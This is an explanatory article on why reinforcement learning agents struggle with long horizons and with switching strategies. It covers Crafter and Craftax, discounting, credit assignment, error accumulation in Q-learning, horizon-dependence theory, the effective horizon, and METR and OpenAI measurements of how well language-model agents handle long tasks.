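# Long-Horizon Planning and Strategy Switching in Reinforcement Learning Agents

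## What do long horizons and strategy changes ask of a reinforcement learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, and its environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) lists successes of the method that include mastering Go, navigating stratospheric balloons and getting robots to walk over difficult ground. Agents trained this way often have trouble when the outcome depends on a long chain of decisions (a long horizon). They also tend to keep using a strategy after it has stopped working.

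### The basic terms, in a survival game

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), involves both long horizons and strategy changes on a small scale. Each game, or episode, takes place in a newly generated world of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies while collecting materials and building tools. The episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

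The agent is the program that controls the player, and the rest of the game is the environment. The state is the full situation at one moment, including the map, the creatures, and the player's inventory and levels of health, food, water and rest. At every step the agent picks one of 17 actions, such as moving one cell west or making a stone pickaxe. Its policy, usually a neural network, assigns each action a probability in a given situation. Rewards are sparse. The agent gets +1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, and it gains or loses 0.1 for each health point regained or lost.

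Collecting a diamond, one of the achievements, takes long preparation. The player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal and iron, plus a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, which the player must make at a table. So the player must first cut down a tree, even though the diamond may come many hundreds of steps later and nothing on the screen at that moment shows that the tree will help to get it.

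In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Crafter to run about 250 times faster, then extended it into a much harder game of the same name as the paper, with nine floors, 43 actions and 67 achievements. Successful runs of the harder game typically take tens of thousands of steps.

### Return, discounting and value

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, in which later rewards usually count for less. With rₜ for the reward at step t and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

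Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

A reinforcement learning agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the reward keeps 86% of its weight at 15 steps, 37% at 100, and about 0.004% at 1,000.

| Discount factor γ | Weight left after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | practically nothing |
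| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9995 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

Craftax gives 1 point for its easiest achievements and 8 for its hardest. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an 8-point achievement is worth more than a 1-point achievement available now only if the agent can reach it within about 200 steps.

Discounting is still useful because it keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end and favours reaching a goal sooner. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets a discount factor of γ as assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 plans as if it had roughly 100 steps left. Moving γ closer to 1 lengthens this horizon, but distant returns are harder to learn from. Matthews and colleagues tried five values between 0.98 and 0.9995 for their main learning method and settled on 0.99, in a game whose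 successful runs last a hundred times longer than the horizon this implies. Their choice is consistent with that difficulty, but the evidence for it is weak because they made only one training run per value.

An agent with a short-sighted objective can still complete long tasks. Crafter also gives rewards for the table, the wooden pickaxe and the furnace, so an agent that pursues each of these in turn gets most of the way to the diamond without giving the diamond any weight. A short-sighted agent struggles when the route has a long stretch without rewards, or when a nearby reward leads away from a larger one.

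The value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there. Standing next to a diamond brings no reward in itself, but the state has a high value if the agent carries an iron pickaxe and a much lower one if it has no tools. The related Q function estimates the expected return after taking a particular action in a particular state.

### Two ways of learning

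Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the fact that the return from one step equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step, Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the agent updates its estimate of the value of s by V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], where η is a small step size. Suppose the agent values its present state at 0.5, moves without reward to a state it values at 0.9, and uses γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1. The bracketed term is 0.391, so the estimate rises from 0.5 to about 0.54. Over many episodes, these updates spread value backward from the diamond to the pickaxe and eventually to the first tree. Q-learning applies the same idea to the Q function, so the agent can then choose the action with the highest estimate. Because each estimate is updated using another estimate, errors also spread backward.

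Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays, records its actions and the returns that followed, and then makes actions with good results more probable. In the classic version, REINFORCE, the network's parameters move in the direction (Gₜ − b)∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), where Gₜ is the return that followed the action, π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to that action, and b is a baseline, typically the expected return from that state. The action becomes more probable if the return is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. The method is weak at credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. An episode that ends with a diamond also reinforces any unnecessary detour along the way, and only averaging over many episodes separates the useful actions from the detour. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*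 (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists noisy updates and the need for a lot of data among the method's drawbacks. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning a value function to serve as the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used for most of the Craftax results, combines such a baseline with a limit on how far each update can move the policy.

### Why memory is necessary

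So far the agent has known the state, but in Crafter it sees only the inventory and a 9-by-7 grid of cells centered on the player, which covers 63 of the map's 4,096 cells. Researchers call such a task partially observable. Places that require different actions can look the same in the image, and an agent whose policy depends only on the current image cannot walk back to a lake that left the screen 300 steps ago.

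In general, the best policy depends on the whole history of observations and actions. Storing and processing all of it soon takes too much memory and computation, so agents work with a summary. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers that it updates with each new observation. A language model works from its context, the text it processes before each reply.

### Strategies, and three kinds of switch

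A strategy is a high-level approach to a task that leaves many detailed choices open. In Crafter, one strategy is to live on the grassland near cows and water, and another is to tunnel into the mountains for iron. An agent following the first strategy still has to choose which cow to chase. A strategy switch replaces one strategy with another.

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, define the distinction precisely for agents that train a language model. They split every training experiment into a strategy and a configuration. The strategy consists of the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages, and the configuration is everything else, such as the learning rate or the data format. An agent changes strategy between two experiments if at least one of the three strategic elements differs. If only the configuration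 differs, they call the change an execution change.

Their definition also divides an agent's shortfall into two parts. Suppose an agent scores 65 with a strategy that could reach at most 70, while another strategy could reach 90. Poor execution accounts for 5 of the missing 25 points, and the choice of strategy accounts for the other 20, which the agent can't recover by tuning its current strategy.

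The number of switches measured depends on how finely the researchers divide behaviour into strategies, since a coarser list yields fewer switches. For a network trained on a game, there is usually no list, so an observer has to infer the strategy from the behaviour. Switching is not good in itself, because an agent that dropped every plan at the first setback would never get to the diamond. The failure at issue is lock-in, which means staying with a first strategy despite evidence against it.

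A Craftax player who happens to find a strong weapon should change strategy within the episode. Matthews and colleagues designed the game so that no fixed strategy works on every floor. For example, the aquatic enemies on one floor typically require ranged weapons, while fire elementals can be defeated only with magic or a suitably enchanted sword. The network's weights usually don't change during play, so the trained policy must already contain both strategies and respond to whatever should trigger the switch.

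Sometimes the environment changes between episodes. Craftax reshuffles the effects of its coloured potions at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot usefully store in its weights which colour heals. It can instead learn to try a potion and keep track of the result. Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to adapt in this way. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that practises in many kitchens so that it can adjust quickly to a new one. Its episodes in one kitchen together form a lifetime. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes meta-reinforcement learning as a fast inner loop that learns the current task and a slow outer loop that improves the inner one.

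Planning is harder when the rules change during an agent's lifetime. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) points out that a record of what used to work can then mislead the agent, but may become useful again if the old conditions return. The agent can respond by updating its weights, or it can keep them fixed and adapt through its context alone. If it relies on context alone, it has to work out which parts of the record still hold.

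During training, the policy itself moves from one strategy to a better one over millions of steps. In early Craftax experiments, every achievement gave the same reward, and agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly and learned to stay out. Matthews and colleagues responded by giving larger rewards for harder achievements. With the new rewards, the stronger agents beat zombies less often as training went on, because zombies live only on the surface and these agents were spending their time underground. Their falling score on this easy achievement reflected a better strategy. But the training process made this switch, and the finished policy may be unable to switch strategies during a game.

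### Agents trained from scratch and language-model agents

An agent trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns everything from its own experience, even that trees yield wood. The main Craftax benchmark allows a billion steps, which would take a human more than six years of uninterrupted play but takes a fast simulator about an hour.

A language-model agent has already learned far more when reinforcement learning begins. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual sequence: the model first learns to predict large amounts of text, then imitates demonstrations written by people, and only then goes through reinforcement learning. In its older form, this last stage involved a single decision, with one prompt, one answer and one score. An agent instead makes many decisions under partial observability, as it calls tools, reads the results and acts again. The software that supplies the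 model's tools, memory and loop is called a harness. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), which covers tasks such as coding and tool use, the agent receives a reward only at the end of the episode, if it succeeds. Rewards are therefore sparser than in Crafter, where the agent receives one for collecting its first piece of wood.

Horizons for the two kinds of agent are hard to compare because researchers count a language model's decisions in different ways. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as one action, while *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats each complete reply as one. A task of 50 replies with 400 tokens each has a horizon of 20,000 if each token is an action, or 50 if each reply is. At γ = 0.99 per action, the final reward keeps essentially none of its weight at the first decision if actions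 are tokens, and about 60% if they are replies. Tasks with a known end allow γ = 1, which removes the discounting but does not make credit assignment easier.

### Why the two weaknesses go together

Planning far ahead and changing strategy are separate abilities. An agent may carry out a long plan without error but never reconsider it, and even a short task can require a change of strategy. Long tasks often require both abilities because the first plan has more chances to turn out wrong. If each stage had an independent 5% chance of disrupting the plan, the plan would be disrupted at least once in 23% of 5-stage tasks and 92% of 50-stage tasks.

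Agents may also become less likely to switch strategies as tasks get longer, even as the need to switch grows. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of very long exploration tasks for language-model agents, identifies "in-context locking" as a root cause of failure, meaning that agents settle on early assumptions or habits and persist with them. The paper also tracks entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, for one model, GLM-4.5. Median entropy fell in all three environments as the record of the task grew longer. This is consistent with locking, but entropy would also fall in an agent that had rightly become sure of its course, so the result has to be interpreted alongside the paper's manual reading of failed runs.

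When rewards are sparse, a long horizon makes it harder to tell when to change strategy. If the only reward comes at the end, an agent can follow a failing plan for thousands of steps with no sign of failure in the reward. Any earlier warning has to come from observations, such as an empty cave or a failed software test, and the agent must have learned to treat them as evidence about the plan.

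## Why does learning get harder as the horizon grows?

A long horizon makes learning harder in at least four ways. The agent seldom succeeds by chance, it cannot easily tell which of its actions led to the reward, errors build up in its value estimates, and the policy it has to learn becomes more complicated. Any one of these problems can prevent an agent from learning.

### Finding a first success

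Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two actions and gives a reward only if all 20 are right. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. With 30 choices, it succeeds about once in a billion. Every failed attempt returns zero reward, so TD learning and policy gradients can't improve the agent until it first succeeds. If the task rewarded each right choice separately, the agent could learn them all in about 20 attempts.

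Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that for any learning algorithm, and for any number of actions A and steps T, there is an environment in which the algorithm must try about half of the Aᵀ possible action sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. Almost every sequence there leads to a state the agent has never seen. Many tasks are easier. For example, if a task has 20 steps, two actions per step and only 20 states, all of which the agent can recognise, an algorithm that counts what it has tried and favours untried actions needs at most about 800 steps (20 states × 2 actions × 20 steps). Keeping such a count is impractical when the states are images or long texts, and the most common deep reinforcement learning methods explore largely at random.

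Language-model agents have an advantage because pretraining already makes sensible actions likely. But an agent that gets each choice right 90% of the time will get 20 choices in a row right in 12% of its attempts, and 200 in a row less than once in a billion attempts. Pretraining therefore only increases the task length at which success becomes rare.

Agents can also fail to plan far ahead even when exploration is easy. The workshop paper *Exploring Long-Horizon Reasoning with Deep RL in Combinatorially Hard Tasks* presents robotics tasks that agents can solve without special exploration methods, but whose best solutions require looking thousands of steps ahead. Standard methods often neglected the long-term effects of actions because they discounted future rewards.

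### One reward for many actions

Once an agent has some successes, it has to work out what caused them. Suppose an episode of H actions ends with a single reward R. Without discounting, the REINFORCE updates for all its actions then add up to

(R − b)[∇log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂) + … + ∇log π(a_H|s_H)],

where b is again the baseline. Every action gets the same multiplier, R − b, whether or not it had anything to do with the result.

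A small example shows how this affects the variance. Suppose the agent makes H choices between two actions, each choice with its own parameter and even odds at the start. Only the first choice affects R, which is 1 if that choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The baseline is 0.5. With the usual logistic formula for the probabilities, each gradient term is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the action. In every episode, the update therefore pushes the first parameter by 0.25 toward the right action and each of the other H − 1 parameters by 0.25 in a random direction.

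The useful part of this update, the signal, has a squared size of 1/16 regardless of episode length. The rest is noise, with a variance of (H − 1)/16 for an episode with H choices. Averaging over N episodes divides that variance by N, so to bring the noise down to the level of the signal, the agent needs about 9 episodes when there are 10 choices and about 999 when there are 1,000. In a neural network, the choices also share parameters, so the noise affects the same weights as the signal.

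The variance does not always grow in proportion to the horizon. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, points out that the variance also depends on the baseline, on how the gradient terms of different actions vary together, and on which episodes the policy produces. In the example, a value function that correctly predicted the reward right after the first choice would make R − b zero for every later action and remove the noise entirely. But such a value function is hard to learn over a long horizon.

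Shared credit also makes it hard to learn which strategies work. If a language-model agent picks a poor approach in its first reply and fails 50 replies later, the basic update applies the same negative multiplier to that choice and to every sound action that followed it.

### Errors that add up

TD learning updates each estimate from the next one, so the next one's error carries over. Suppose a task has 4,096 steps and no discounting, and every update leaves an estimate 0.01 above its target. The last estimate is then 0.01 too high, the one before it is 0.02 too high, and the first is about 41 too high.

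An agent can shorten the chain with multi-step updates. A 64-step update sums the next 64 recorded rewards and estimates only the value of the state after them. The chain then has 64 links, and the same error of 0.01 per update adds up to 0.64.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that the addition is exact. Write the error of a single update as eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁, the gap between an estimate and its one-step target. For the true values this gap is zero. Subtracting the true values and summing from step t to the end leaves

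error of Qₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}.

The total error depends on whether the individual errors point in the same direction. If they are random and nearly independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of updates.

| Individual errors | 4,096 one-step updates | 64 updates of 64 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 each, all in the same direction | 41 | 0.64 |
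| About 0.01 each, in random directions | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its target uses the action with the highest estimate, and the network often overestimates that action's value. Discounting limits how much these errors add up. At γ = 0.99, overestimates of 0.01 at each step add up to at most about 1, but the agent then gives almost no weight to rewards a thousand steps away.

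### The combination-lock experiment

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) designed a task in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* to test whether such errors accumulate in neural networks. Their "combination lock" has H states in a fixed random order and two actions. In each state, one action is correct and moves the agent one state forward, while the other sends it back to the first state. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state, where the reward is 0 and the episode ends. Rewards are not discounted, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left, and the researchers could compare the network's estimates with it.

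Random play would almost never open a lock with hundreds of states. Park and colleagues removed this difficulty by training on recorded data that covered every state and action evenly. They compared one-step and 64-step updates in DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Each version got the type of dataset that suited it best, which for the 64-step version was runs of 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions. Both versions had the same correct values to learn and trained for 5 million updates.

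As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the success rate of the one-step version fell faster than that of the 64-step version. The two versions had similar TD errors, meaning that their estimates matched their own targets about equally well. But the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. A low TD error therefore does not show that a value function is accurate.

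Park and colleagues also tried larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network, a lagging copy of the network that supplies the targets. These changes gave little or no improvement, while the 64-step version did far better with a network of the original size. The experiment shows that one-step learning scales poorly, but the researchers note that some untried combination, such as a much larger network with a very low learning rate, might still succeed. Multi-step updates also improved results on many of their simulated robotics tasks, which used up to a billion recorded steps of training data.

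Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified lock, and the one-step error rose by three orders of magnitude between 512 and 4,096 states. If each update contributed the same error, a chain eight times as long would accumulate only about eight times as much, so the individual errors must have grown too. One possible reason is that a one-step update moves value back only one state at a time, so the early states may not have received accurate values from the goal even after a million updates.

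Their version also shows that the 64-step updates depended on clean data. When the researchers replaced as few as 0.2% of the later actions with wrong ones, the 64-step version diverged. A long update counts everything that happened after an action, so a mistake 40 steps later makes the first action look bad. The researchers' own method extends an update through a recorded action only if the network rates that action at least as highly as the alternatives. Its error was lower than that of both other versions at every horizon. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) presents another way to reduce the accumulated error, using inequalities that the values must satisfy across several steps.

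These results mainly concern agents that learn values from recorded data, as in robotics. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park writes that policy-gradient methods accumulate much less bias but have higher variance. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, so credit assignment is usually a bigger problem there than accumulating bias.

### Fitting a policy to distant goals

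Even with perfect values, an agent still has to learn a policy that turns them into actions. Park and colleagues argue that this becomes harder as goals move further away, and that this is a separate cause of difficulty from errors in the values. In a maze, an agent can usually head straight for a spot a few steps away. For a spot on the far side, the right first step depends on the layout of the whole maze, and moving the goal to the other side of a wall may reverse that step. The network therefore has to fit a more complicated function.

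A longer horizon also makes it harder to choose actions by their values, because the differences between those values shrink. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on reaching a goal, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a wrong move adds two steps. If the goal is 10 steps away, the right move is worth 0.018 more than the wrong one. At 500 steps the difference is 0.00013, which even a small error in the value function can hide.

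Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on distant goals can make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. These agents learn from recorded behaviour by treating a later state in the recording as if it had been the goal. The researchers varied how far ahead these training goals lay. In the tests, a perfect planner broke each task into nearby subgoals, so every agent faced the same short-range problem. Agents that only imitated the recorded actions got much worse as their training goals became more distant. Agents trained with reinforcement learning declined less, and how much less depended on the learning method.

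Learning gets harder because a distant goal often contains little information about the next action. For example, a robot can place three cubes in six different orders that all end in the same arrangement, so the final arrangement does not show which cube to pick up first. Under standard conditions, the information a future state gives about the current action provably never increases as that state moves further away. A network trained on distant goals learns to rely more on the current state and less on the goal, and it continues to do so when the goal is nearby.

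To test whether this habit causes the poor performance, Zhou, Dong and Kao trained long-range policies to copy how strongly a short-range policy responds to each part of the state. Success on three-cube tasks rose from 4% to 30%, which supports their explanation. Distance alone does not determine the outcome, though, because agents did well with some distant training goals as long as most were close.

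### When theory allows long horizons

Some theorems suggest that a long horizon need not matter much. Until 2020, all known guarantees on the number of episodes an agent needs grew at least in proportion to the horizon, and Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that some such growth was unavoidable. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They proved that the number of episodes needed grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of the horizon. If everything else stays the same, making the horizon 16 times longer, from 256 steps to 4,096, multiplies the required episodes by at most about 3.4.

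Their algorithm achieves this by reusing data. It starts from a finite list of policies that is certain to include a nearly optimal one. To evaluate a policy without playing it, the algorithm builds an artificial episode from recorded data. In each state, it looks up an unused outcome of the action the policy would take and moves to the state that followed. The algorithm can therefore test a huge number of policies with a limited number of real episodes.

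The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can tell them apart.
- An action taken in a given state has the same probabilities of leading to each next state throughout the episode.
- Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode, so a longer task does not put more reward at stake.
- The measure of cost is the number of episodes, and longer episodes contain more steps to learn from.

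The guarantee scales with the fifth power of the number of states. It is therefore consistent with the combination lock, where a longer task also has more states. Making the lock 16 times longer multiplies that factor by 16⁵, or about a million. The algorithm is also impractical to run because it has to evaluate every policy on a list whose length grows exponentially with the numbers of states and actions.

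Later work removed the dependence on the horizon altogether. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) showed that the number of episodes needed stays constant as the horizon grows if the numbers of states and actions are fixed. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounded the total reward an agent loses while it learns. Over K episodes with S states and A actions, the bound is √(SAK) + S⁸A³, apart from logarithmic factors that do not involve the horizon. With 10 states and 4 actions, the second term is 6.4 billion. An agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so the bound guarantees nothing until it has played billions of episodes, although it might learn much sooner in practice. The result also requires the rules to stay the same throughout an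 episode. If they can change from step to step, some growth with the horizon is generally unavoidable.

These conditions don't hold for deep networks. An agent in Crafter hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so it must generalise from similar states. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves that the data needed can then grow exponentially with the horizon again, even when a linear function of the available features predicts every optimal action with a clear margin. Even enough data may not be sufficient. In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) proved, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that computing time can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the optimal values are linear in known features.

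*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves nearly horizon-free guarantees beyond small state spaces, for agents that learn a nonlinear model of the environment. The guarantees assume that the set of candidate models includes the true one. The method must also find the most promising plan across all models that fit the data, which is computationally intractable in general. Practical deep agents do not run these algorithms, so the guarantees do not apply to them.

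### The effective horizon

Worst-case theorems are little help in predicting which environments an agent can solve. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan studied this question in 155 environments from common benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every state in each environment, which let them calculate exact values and compare them with the results of PPO and DQN.

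In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could play optimally by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest average return if all later actions are random. This rule worked in 80 of the 95 environments where PPO found an optimal policy, but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO failed.

The researchers turned this finding into an algorithm and a measure of difficulty. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with m episodes of random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. Over T steps with A possible actions, this requires T²Aᵏm steps of experience, which can be written as T²A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest value of the exponent k + log_A m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It depends on both how far ahead the agent must search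 exhaustively and how many random episodes it needs to tell good actions from bad ones.

If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the full horizon. The effective horizon is very short if each correct action earns a point. It stays short even when the agent receives all the points at the end, because random play after a correct first action still leads to a higher average score than after a wrong one. A late reward is therefore much easier to learn from when it reflects partial success.

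For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵ steps of experience. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the estimate to about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the lower estimate is still too high by a factor of about a hundred or more, compared with many trillions for the worst-case formula.

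Across the environments that PPO solved, estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would find an optimal policy within 5 million steps.

These environments were deterministic. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues added a 25% chance at each step that the environment would repeat the previous action. They also replaced the exact calculations with neural networks trained on random play. The resulting algorithm solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

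Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the environment, and the measure does not account for a network's ability to generalise between similar states. The original 155 environments had horizons of at most 200 steps. For full-length Atari games, the researchers could only compare learning curves. Their simple algorithm beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and one of them in three more. This is weaker evidence that the explanation holds over thousands of steps.

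## How well do current agents manage long tasks?

In late 2026, the best language-model agents can finish software tasks that would take a person about a working week. They do much worse on everyday research work, and worse still when the result can't be checked automatically.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times longer, although the improvement would hardly show on a short test. For an 80% chance of success, an agent that is right 99% of the time can attempt only about 22 steps.

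This formula treats every mistake as fatal, but most mistakes aren't. An agent that mistypes a command can read the error message and try again. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage. The number of steps it has an even chance of completing without a fatal mistake then grows from 69 to about 693, not counting the steps spent on repairs. An agent can therefore get better at long tasks by repairing more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

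An agent can recover from an error only if there is a visible sign of it and the agent can still correct it. In Crafter, for example, a player can turn around after walking in the wrong direction but can't recover from dying. One error can also cause others, as when an agent treats a failed command as successful and builds on the result. Real agents may therefore last much longer than the formula predicts, or fail sooner.

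### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In the original procedure, as described in a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid people extra for speed or success on a set of software tasks, stopped them after eight hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. AI models attempted the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time, and the model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon does not necessarily work for five hours, and human time is only loosely related to the number of decisions a task requires.

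Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks that take a person about a work week. The earlier values in the table come from emptysqua.re, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by the METR researcher Cotra (2026). METR changed its set of tasks over this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

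| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

In the original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year. The latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

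The compounding formula does not fit these results well. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. A logistic curve drawn through GPT-5's two horizons is flatter than the formula, with lower success on short tasks and higher success on long ones:

| Human time for the task | Constant error rate | Logistic curve |
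|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 92% | 84% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours | 6% | 24% |
| 18 hours | 0.4% | 16% |

Error recovery would flatten the curve at the long end, but so would a mix of easy and hard tasks of the same length, since some 18-hour tasks are tedious for a person but simple for a model. The curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The horizons of the newest models are also uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the model had nearly saturated the test. In the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated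 doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. That estimate could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

Equal multiples of human time don't always represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, so this objection applies mostly to earlier models' progress.

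The more serious limitation is that agents struggle with tasks that require judgment, which METR added for its November update. It asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use, and the staff judged none of the designs good enough. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this weakness to training. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A new research direction may take months to show results, so an agent can't collect many rewards for choosing one.

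### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at about 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to data up to July summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

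A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that agents succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. METR puts that 50% horizon at about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates a horizon on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

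The comparison is rougher than these ratios suggest. Naam extrapolated the longer horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, and METR did not measure them. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam's essay discusses. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may choose harder ones as agents improve. Even so, a gap of more than tenfold is too large to attribute confidently to these problems. Real work often comes with vague instructions and no automatic way to check the result.

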